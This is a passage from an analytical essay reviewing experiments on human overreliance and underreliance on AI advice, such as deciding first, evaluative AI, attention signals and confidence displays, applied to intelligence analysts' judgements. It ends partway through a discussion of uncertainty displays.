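Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and so reject good advice along with bad. The best evidence of this comes from professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. The AI was a real image classifier that the radiologists' employer, the pet healthcare company Mars, was considering using. It estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those at 60 per cent or above. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing the AI's output, and could then revise them.

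Those eight radiologists almost never changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, at 94 per cent against 90, judged against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists. Each finding is either present or absent, so when a radiologist and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. Going by these rounded figures, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements where the radiologists kept their diagnosis, which is a lot of underreliance.

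The radiologists who saw the AI's output at once ended at 91 per cent, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. They followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI flagged findings it rated above 60 per cent, and the flag itself influenced them. Findings just above that threshold are hardly more likely to be real than those just below, but these radiologists reported 48 per cent of those just above and only 20 per cent of those just below. Those who decided first reported 40 and 25 per cent.

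On the findings where radiologists seldom disagree, and the answer key is therefore most reliable, the results were:

| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI at once | 96% | 62% |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves average accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94 per cent of the time, it would lose about eight correct answers for each error it prevented. The margins of error are wide, so the true numbers could be quite different, but the direction fits the formula for when review helps, so the case for deciding first weakens as the AI improves.

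The flags had little effect on findings that need immediate care. Radiologists in both groups reported about two-thirds of the ones the AI flagged, perhaps because they looked harder when the animal's life was at stake. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive. Analysts might also take more care with an obviously critical question, but the fuel figure doesn't look critical until somebody notices that the attack hypothesis depends on it.

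When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who had decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. If the pattern holds more widely, an independent-first workflow produces useful warnings to recheck the evidence, but people ignore them.

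Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished task takes effort, which makes late advice easy to disregard. They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than sticking to it, even when the reversal had improved the outcome.

People who commit to an answer first do not always stick to it. Green and Chen's participants improved on their first predictions after seeing the advice. They were lay people with a bonus for accuracy and no professional reputation to protect. They also gave probabilities, which anyone can move by ten points without admitting a mistake, while a radiologist who withdraws a finding has to change a yes to a no. It would be sensible to ask analysts for probabilities too.

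Recording a person's first judgement also shows when they have refused good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement alone cannot show whether someone relied on the AI. Fogliato and colleagues could count 70 revisions because their software stored both answers. The other eleven radiologists had no stored first answer, so nobody can say how often they dropped a correct diagnosis when they saw that the AI hadn't flagged it.

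An editor could also use the stored answers. If an analyst put the chance of attack at 60 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 20 per cent and stayed at 60, the editor could ask the analyst what the AI had missed.

Such a record does not make anyone change their mind, and it could make doing so more embarrassing if managers read it. Fogliato and colleagues propose another remedy, which they did not test. People would see the AI's output immediately but would have to give written reasons for departing from it when the AI's confidence was high and the finding was critical.

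### Time costs and deadlines

Deciding first added no measurable time in the X-ray experiment. Radiologists who decided first took a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for those who saw the AI's output immediately. But individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real increase.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured the tradeoff between accuracy and time with and without time pressure. In the study, 316 online participants used lists of symptoms and rules to choose the best of several drugs for imaginary aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best drug 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw a timer with a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

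| | No timer, AI at once | No timer, own answer first | Timer, AI at once | Timer, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 | 41 | 55 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong or second-best answer | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Average score (half a point for second-best) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Without the timer, no difference between the two workflows was statistically significant. With the timer, deciding first took about a third longer and reduced overreliance, while average scores stayed about the same.

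Whether deciding first is worth the extra time depends on the work. At these speeds, someone who sees the AI's answer at once gets through about 88 puzzles an hour and earns 65 points, while someone who decides first gets through about 65 puzzles and earns 50 points. The faster workflow is better for sorting a long queue of cables, where an occasional mistake does little harm. Deciding first adds only 14 seconds, which is negligible for a single judgement on which an adversary may have planted false reports.

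Time pressure may also create habits that last after it ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they stayed fast without it. If analysts do the same, they could keep using shortcuts learned in a crisis after it is over.

An agency could require a first judgement only where it helps most. Participants who overrelied on the AI more in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles with the timer running, deciding first raised accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent among the half of participants who overrelied more, but it slowed the others down with little benefit. This was an exploratory analysis of artificial puzzles, so it justifies a trial with analysts but not yet a policy.

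Offering AI advice only some of the time can increase overreliance. Without the timer, people who received immediate advice on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who received it on every puzzle.

### Language models and essays

These experiments used simulated AI, a statistical model and an image classifier, and each question had a short answer. A language model also supplies arguments and wording, so seeing its answer first could influence much more of an analyst's work.

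*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested this with an essay task based on documents, which is much closer to what analysts do. Participants had a language model at the start, late in the task, throughout or not at all. With enough time, early or continuous access tended to lower essay scores compared with having no model, while late access best preserved them. With too little time, people who had the model from the start wrote the best essays, and late access hardly helped.

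People who had the model from the start also developed fewer distinct arguments and returned to the documents less than those who had worked alone first. When time was short they still wrote better essays, so an editor who saw only the finished text would not notice that they had been less engaged.

The essay result is less favourable to deciding first under time pressure than the alien puzzle result, where deciding first took longer but did not reduce accuracy per puzzle. An essay writer with a fixed deadline cannot take longer. Neither can an analyst with a briefing at noon, who may do worse with a half-finished argument and late help than with help from the start.

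Most chatbots already give advice only on request, but people can ask again every time they get stuck. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports that people who overrelied on a model while solving quizzes did this. Those who overrelied little consulted the model once, made sure they understood its answer and finished the work alone. People brought these habits with them, so the comparison does not show that consulting the model less would have made anyone more careful, but it does show that some people can see a model's answer early and still think for themselves.

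### When the first judgement takes days

The short-answer tasks took from seconds to a few minutes each. Judging whether six brigades will attack may take a week, and by then the analyst may have defended a view in two meetings. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that people trust their first answers more when each takes about a minute than when it takes ten seconds. If the same is true of longer tasks, an analyst will be very reluctant to give up a week's work because of a late answer from an AI. That reluctance is likely to be greatest when the AI comments on a finished draft.

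Smaller first judgements should be easier to revise. In the matrix of hypotheses, the analyst could mark whether four days' fuel counts against an attack, then see the AI's mark for that cell before moving to the next. Each step would then be about the size of the tasks in these experiments. The analyst could also record a rough probability after the first day's reading, when they have less of a position to defend.

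In the laboratory, the only thing that changes between the first answer and the second is that the AI's answer appears, so a revision shows the AI's influence. An analyst working over a week also receives new cables, and a move from 50 per cent to 35 may be a response to one of them. To separate the two influences, the software would need to collect the analyst's estimate again just before revealing the AI's.

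A harder problem arises when an AI has already chosen what the analyst reads. In the experiments with defendants, X-rays and alien puzzles, participants had the same case material whether they saw the AI's answer early or late. An analyst may instead begin with a recommender's first page of results. If the AI works from the same page, it and the analyst may both put the chance of attack at 15 per cent because the cable about fresh blood was not on that page.

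The recorded judgement should therefore list the reports the analyst had opened by then, marking those a recommender had suggested and those the analyst had read only in summary. A reviewer could then see that both estimates rested on the same first page of results and ask someone to search the rest before treating the agreement as confirmation.

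## Experiments on questions, counter-evidence and other prompts to active judgement

An independent-first workflow still ends with the AI's answer on the screen. A designer can also change what the AI supplies, so that the analyst has to finish the reasoning. Suppose the software holds the usual reports on the six brigades, including the summary that wrongly gives the whole force four days' fuel. It could present them in any of these ways:

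| Design | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "An attack is unlikely, because the force holds four days' fuel." Buttons: Accept, Edit |
| Question | "If the force holds four days' fuel, does it follow that no attack is coming?" |
| Evidence for and against | Columns for exercise, attack and bluff, each listing the reports for and against it, with no favourite marked |
| Explanation only | "Fuel: strong weight. Blood deliveries: moderate weight." No conclusion |
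| Attention signal | A red flag beside the fuel summary: "This item is critical" |
| Opposing case | "You judged an attack unlikely. Here is the best argument that one is coming." |
| Plan check | "Step 3 applies the fuel figure to all six brigades. What does that step assume?" |

The plan check comes closest to the actual mistake, though only because this plan happens to spell out the faulty step.

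### A question in place of a conclusion

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested the question design on a logic task. Participants (210, according to the MIT Media Lab) judged whether statements were logically valid. One group had no help, one saw an AI's verdict with an explanation, and one saw the relevant information turned into a question. The group that got questions was better than both others at spotting flawed statements. They also reported more desire to check the information against other sources, though people who say they want to check a source don't always do it.

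A question about logic tests the step from the evidence to the conclusion. The question in the table might well make an analyst think of resupply, since four days' fuel doesn't rule out an attack if trucks can bring more. But it doesn't prompt the analyst to check the four-day figure, so they could answer it thoughtfully without opening the intercept.

Questions can also give the answer away. If the software asks one only when it detects a weak argument, analysts will learn to treat the question as a recommendation to reject the argument. Designers therefore need to know how people respond to questions about sound arguments as well as flawed ones. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, presents the technique as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

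### Evidence for every hypothesis

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the third design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it evaluative AI. Most decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. An evaluative system gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the choice to the person. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be better for large numbers of decisions, which in intelligence work would include sorting 10,000 cables a week.

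The screen looks like Heuer's matrix with the cells already filled in. One way to fill them is to calculate the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis *h* and an item *x* is

log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ].

The fraction compares how often the item turns up when the hypothesis is true with how often it turns up when it is false. If fresh blood reached field hospitals before 60 per cent of past attacks but in only 5 per cent of the build-ups that ended without one, the ratio is 12. Its logarithm is positive, so the item supports the hypothesis that an attack is coming. If nightly television footage preceded 20 per cent of attacks and 80 per cent of the other build-ups, the ratio is a quarter, its logarithm is negative, and the item counts against an attack. Tanks at the border appear in every case, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

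Adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the two items together multiply the odds of an attack by three. An analyst who started with a probability of 20 per cent would move to about 43 per cent.

The addition is valid only if the items are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If two cables repeat the same source, that source's evidence is counted twice. The percentages also have to be estimated, and no agency has a long record of comparable invasions to base them on.

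*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on house sales, which are more plentiful. In the experiment, 302 lay people estimated how likely each of 12 houses was to have a low, medium or high price, given six facts such as its age and location. A simple statistical classifier supplied the weights of evidence, and the researchers chose the houses so that its prediction was wrong for half of them. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, which is the explanation-only design. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels.

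| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evidence for every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and whether they were right. People using evaluative AI had the lowest error and took no measurable extra time.

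However, the classifier in this experiment was unusually bad, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with a recommendation, evaluative AI cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates held for a better classifier, evaluative AI would produce more right answers than a recommendation only if the classifier was right less than about 76 per cent of the time. Even that figure assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the correct price from the two that remained.

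The explanation-only group did worse because they couldn't tell which hypothesis the evidence supported. An explanation such as "Fuel: strong weight" is hard to use without the hypothesis. Many ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses. Gajos and Mamykina had better results with this design in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), and Le and colleagues think the link between the explanation and the answer was clearer in that task.

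To see how people used the evidence, Le and colleagues ran the task again with 95 new participants, who wrote down the reason for each choice. They kept this group separate because having to give a reason is itself a prompt to think. For all but two of the houses, people who saw evidence for every price cited the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some noticed that two prices had about equally strong support, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

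They also depended on that evidence. For one expensive house, everything on the screen pointed to a medium price, and everyone in the group chose medium. A state that plants reports is trying to put analysts in the same position, where all the evidence they see points to the wrong answer.

Not every test has favoured evaluative AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to reason much as people do with ordinary recommendations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

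Security analysts do something closer to intelligence work when they decide whether an automated alert means somebody is breaking into a network. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests which background data to look at for each alert, such as packet counts. It then shows evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending one. Thirteen people classified alerts with and without the assistant. With it, they were 21.1 per cent more accurate and took 24 per cent less time.

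The result is encouraging, but none of the 13 was a security analyst, and the assistant was trained to suggest data using simulated analysts because records of real ones were scarce. The gain may also have come from the assistant picking out the right data, in which case it is weak evidence about the effect of withholding a recommendation. Picking out data also carries the risk, described earlier for recommenders, that everyone ends up looking where past users looked.

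### A flag with no advice

An attention signal marks a moment as important without recommending a decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested such signals with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters, in an experiment described in their 2025 working paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*. The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games, a chess engine showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest they had no help.

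Showing players the move helped them most on that move, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Flags helped less at first but led to stronger play on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to a loss of engagement. In their account, players accepted the engine's move quickly, put in less effort, and had no plan ready when the help stopped. In another chess study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that the best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly, which people may fail to do. The engine may instead have led its users into positions too difficult for them. Slower play afterwards fits either explanation. If the second is right, the engine should suggest moves that the player can follow up.

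An analyst who accepts an AI's subtle hypothesis about the neighbouring country's president may be unable to answer an editor's follow-up question, either because they stopped thinking or because they would never have reached the hypothesis alone.

The flag alone gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players needed more help. That suggests giving experienced analysts flags and new analysts fuller help, although new analysts also have the most to learn from working things out.

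A chess engine's signals are also far more reliable than an intelligence tool's could be. A tool that flagged the tanks but not the fuel summary would draw the analyst's attention to the wrong item, and the analyst might assume that the unflagged figure was reliable.

### An argument for the other side

Intelligence services have long asked analysts to play devil's advocate against a judgement their colleagues favour. A language model can do this at any hour, and analysts can overrule it without causing resentment.

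The fact that the model objects tells the analyst nothing, though, because a model instructed to object will do so whether the judgement is right or wrong. A colleague who volunteers a doubt has usually noticed something. The model's objections may also be equally well argued in both cases. If analysts respond to the quality of the prose, they will abandon good judgements along with bad ones, and both *r* and *f* will rise.

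An objection is useful when it contains something the analyst can check. "The adversary may be deceiving you" applies to any assessment, but "Field hospitals received fresh blood on Tuesday, and your draft doesn't mention it" gives the analyst a specific report to check. A designer could require every objection to cite a report and could put the reports that the analyst has not opened at the top of the list.

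A milder version anticipates a mistake instead of attacking a conclusion. The software might show: "Many readers take the television footage as a sign that the force will stay put. The footage would also suit a state that wants its attack to look like a bluff." *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests this principle with explanations that set the AI's reasoning beside the answer a person would probably give. Compared with explanations of the AI's answer alone, they improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. The software has to predict what the analyst will get wrong, which is easier for a common error than for a new crisis.

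### Checking the AI's plan

Generative tools increasingly show a plan before or beside a long draft. The plan for an assessment might list the reports to summarise, the fuel figure to extract, the hypotheses to compare and the order of the argument. Mistakes should be easier to find in the plan because it is much shorter than the draft.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people examine such a plan. In July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, among them an analysis of product reviews and a news summary. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the texts. The researchers planted one error in three of the plans, such as a missing step, and each error carried through to the draft. Participants first rated how ready the work was. Then they did one of four things:

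- clicked a "Proceed" button;
- chose a step and said what the AI had assumed in making it;
- picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed;
- answered both kinds of question.

After that they rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers checked for the planted errors.

People who answered the assumptions question changed their rating more often than those who only clicked a button, and they had the lowest rate of overreliance. People who answered the what-if question had the highest rate of any group. But after correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference in overreliance was between those two groups. Neither the questions on their own nor the two together led to significantly less overreliance than the button.

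Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to allow for differences between people and tasks, but its results contradict the raw ones. In the model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered the assumptions question as for people who clicked the button. The model ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse of the raw order, though Ghosh and colleagues describe the two orders as consistent. It also reverses the raw finding that people did worse on the flawed drafts. Perhaps the researchers coded accuracy backwards in the model, in which case the assumptions question did lead to more accurate feedback than the button. As published, the results don't settle whether the question helps or harms.

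The evidence on engagement is clearer. People who had to examine the assumptions behind one step usually examined several. In separate interviews, seven of 12 people had looked at the source material only after seeing the AI's work, and the questions often led participants to return to the source material.

Participants' opinions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well the prompts worked. Those who answered both questions found them significantly more helpful than those who answered only one, although they did no better than those who answered only the assumptions question. Self-reported critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, including the group that only clicked a button. In the interviews, where people tried the button and each question, nobody said the button had supported critical thinking.

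For some designs, there is little evidence beyond users' own reports. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. Four students thought aloud while using it, and their comments suggest that it made them more aware of what they were borrowing. Analysts might like such a display too, but they could still miss a wrong figure in a paragraph they knew was mostly machine-written.

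### When only disagreement takes effort

Many review screens let people accept an AI's output with one click but make them explain or correct it if they disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects people's ability to catch errors. They gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They put a figure beside each table that they had written themselves but presented as an AI's. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect, and half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

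The people with this extra step missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and how long they took.

The extra step lowered both *r* and *f*, which is a poor trade-off where an adversary may have planted the error. The result also counts against Fogliato and colleagues' proposal to require radiologists to give written reasons when they disagree with a confident AI.

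An alternative is to make accepting take some work too, for example by requiring users to highlight the sentence that supports the fuel figure. Beck and colleagues varied only the effort of rejecting, so this still needs testing.

Participants would not have caught every mistake by trying harder. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Attributing one brigade's fuel figure to the whole force is like taking a number from the wrong category, and a careful reader should notice it. Deciding whether "four days" means four days of driving or of combat is more like applying the reporting rules, and no prompt can supply the knowledge needed to do that.

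A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence, or because people were already trying. Among those who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism was useful here because the supposed AI was wrong on four of the seven tables that the researchers scored, but it would be less useful with a more accurate AI.

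### Prompts that people click through

Asking an analyst what would change a judgement may prompt useful thought at first, but by the two-hundredth time the software asks, the analyst may have a stock answer. None of the results above can show how quickly that happens. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, and Le and colleagues' at most 25 minutes. Beck and colleagues' participants sped up, from an average of 71 seconds per table on the first three tables to 48 seconds on the rest, but either practice or boredom could explain that.

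Analysts will probably start dismissing prompts without reading them if most checks find nothing. If a tool is right 98 per cent of the time and prompts the analyst to check each of 50 outputs a day, on average 49 of those checks will find no error. If somebody could identify in advance the two or three items on which a judgement depends, prompting checks on only those items would interrupt the analyst less and find more per interruption.

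What the prompt asks for also matters. Suppose the AI has drafted this judgement: "An attack in the next month is unlikely (20 per cent). The force lacks the fuel for sustained operations." Before the analyst can send it to an editor, one version of the software requires them to tick a box labelled "I have reviewed the sources and considered alternatives." The analyst can do this in two seconds, and the record is the same whether they spent the morning on the intercepts or opened none of them. If the judgement turns out to be wrong, the record will mainly be used to assign blame.

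Another version shows an empty field with the questions "Which report would change this judgement if it turned out to be wrong? How far would your estimate move?" The analyst has to look for the report the judgement most depends on, which in this case is the fuel intercept. The analyst writes that if the force had three weeks' fuel, the chance of attack would be 45 per cent. After writing that, most people would want to reread the intercept, which covers only one brigade.

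Nothing forces the analyst to answer well. A generic answer such as "New reporting on intentions" would fit almost any assessment. The software can reject an answer that contains no report number, but it can't check whether the number is the right one. An analyst in a hurry could also paste in a chatbot's answer. Even Ghosh and colleagues' assumptions question had this weakness, since people could pick from ready-made options and no answer counted as wrong.

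An editor who reads the answers in the field can tell a real one from a stock one. An occasional reply such as "why that report and not the blood deliveries?" gives the analyst a reason to think about the next answer. If nobody reads the answers, analysts will soon give stock ones, which take longer than ticking a box but require no more thought.

An agency could look for signs of the decline. Analysts who give stock answers repeat the same text, and those who click through dismiss prompts very quickly. Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject everything. The best test is to plant errors in the first month and again in the sixth, and compare how many the same analysts catch each time.

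## Experiments on showing uncertainty, explanations and sources

A tool can show analysts which outputs to check instead of interrupting them with questions. It might put a confidence percentage, a few lines of reasoning or a link to the intercept beside the fuel figure. Some of these additions help people find errors, but others mainly make the output more believable.

### What "90% confident" refers to

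Suppose the screen reads "The force holds four days' fuel. Confidence: 90%." At least three things could be wrong:

- The source may be wrong. The officer on the intercept could be mistaken, or could know that someone is listening.
- The model may have misread the source. The officer was talking about one brigade, not six.
- The judgement that an attack is unlikely may not follow, since trucks could resupply the force.

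If a source has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the reading of it 90 per cent and the inference from it 70 per cent, each assuming the previous step holds, all three hold only about half the time. A language model's confidence figure mostly concerns the reading, because the model has little to go on beyond the text. The figure should be high if the model summarised an intercept perfectly, even if a hostile service planted the intercept.

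Each problem also needs different work. An analyst can resolve doubts about the reading in a minute by opening the intercept, but doubts about the source require more reporting, and doubts about the inference require an argument with a colleague. The analyst can't tell from a single percentage which of these to do. A better display would have three entries, and would leave the source entry blank if nobody had assessed the source.

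### Likelihood, confidence and the words for them

Directive 203, the US analytic standard, distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while analytic confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support the judgement. An analyst might put the chance of attack at 20 per cent with low confidence because the estimate relies heavily on one intercept. A second intercept could then move the estimate to 45 per cent. With high confidence, the same 20 per cent would be much harder to shift. The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

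AI engineers use "confidence" to mean the probability that an output is right. An analyst who sees "Confidence: 90%" could easily mistake it for high analytic confidence and assume that the model had assessed the sources, which it had not.

The directive also fixes what the words for likelihood mean, as does the yardstick that British agencies use:

| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
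| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

An estimate of 42 per cent is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which has no term for 22 per cent. Software that drafts reports for both countries should keep the number as well as the word.

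When probability phrases have no fixed numerical ranges, even the people who write an estimate can disagree about what it means. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, recalled that a 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Ranges help only if readers see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements containing the directive's terms. Without the ranges, people's interpretations matched the directive 32 per cent of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised that to 66 per cent, but a pop-up or a link to the full table made little difference.

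Chatbots express uncertainty in looser phrases, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 per cent when it began "I'm quite sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so there may have been as few as 25 responses per phrase. Still, a drafting tool that swapped "pretty" for "quite" to vary its style could change how much people rely on it.

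### How a wrong percentage causes overreliance

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 outputs it marks "90%", about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, its stated confidence is too high.

In the earlier verification example, a missed error took up two hours of the analyst's time and opening the source took 15 minutes. If 10 per cent of outputs were wrong, as the label implies, a check would save 12 minutes on average, less than the time it takes, so skipping it would make sense. At the real error rate of 30 per cent, a check saves 36 minutes. An analyst who believes the label skips every check and accepts all 30 errors in 100 outputs. An analyst with no label who had noticed how often the tool was wrong would have checked. The display causes the overreliance, even though the analyst reasons sensibly from the number it shows.

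An agency can detect a gap this large by checking only 20 outputs marked "90%". If the label were accurate, only about one such batch in 90 would contain six or more errors. At a 30 per cent error rate, more than half would.

The agency can then correct the label without changing the model. Its engineers group past outputs by stated confidence, count how many in each group proved right, and show that share instead, so that "90%" becomes "70%". This requires past outputs with known answers and future cases that resemble them. It could work for fuel figures, but there are too few known answers about the president's intentions. An adversary who plants a new kind of false report also makes the old record misleading.

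Calibration isn't enough by itself, either. Imagine two perfectly calibrated tools that are each right on 70 of 100 outputs. The first marks every output "70%", which doesn't show where the errors are. The second marks 50 outputs "96%", of which 48 are right, and 50 outputs "44%", of which 22 are right. An analyst who checked only the 44% group would cover 28 of the 30 errors.

How engineers get a confidence figure from a language model also matters. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a fact-checking study revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model classified 73 per cent of statements correctly when they used the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", but 67.5 per cent when they asked it to state a percentage, barely better than calling every statement true. Word probabilities aren't readily available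 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, so they used its stated percentages, which often looked rounded. They recalibrated the scores before analysing them, so their results show that Sol is more accurate than GPT-4o, but not that an analyst could take its "90%" at face value.

### When an accurate score improves decisions

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants guessed first, then chose between their own answer and that of the AI, a statistical model trained on the same census. Some also saw the AI's confidence in plain terms, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people.

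People who saw the model's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. A designer would want this change, but final accuracy did not improve.

The participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. A low confidence score was a good reason not to rely on the model, but the participants' own guesses were less accurate than the model's even where its confidence was lowest. When the score was high, they had seldom disagreed with the model anyway.

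A confidence score is therefore most useful when the analyst knows something the model doesn't about the cases where it is unsure. For example, a low score on the fuel summary could help an analyst who knows that the neighbour's brigades report their fuel separately, but not one who knows only what is in the summary. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants this kind of extra knowledge by showing them marital status, which they hid from the model. This made little difference, perhaps because the model lost only about one point of accuracy without it. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because each version had only nine participants.

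People also weigh the AI's answer against their own confidence, which may be badly calibrated too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42 per cent for each extra point of confidence they had in their first answer.

### Doubt in words, scores and colours

The wording of a language model's answer can also show uncertainty. Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered difficult yes/no medical questions. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot and were right half the time. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These participants agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no such phrases (75 per cent against 81) and gave more correct answers (73 per cent against 64). An impersonal version,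 such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

The hedging phrases helped by making people more suspicious of an AI that was wrong half the time. They did not show people which answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge. A third group, which had no AI, did just as well, at 74 per cent. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

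Expressions of doubt are more useful when they match the model's internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

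A single score for a whole answer can't show which claim is doubtful, so showing uncertainty in more detail seems sensible. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

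| | No uncertainty | One score | Score per argument | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Correct answers overall | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

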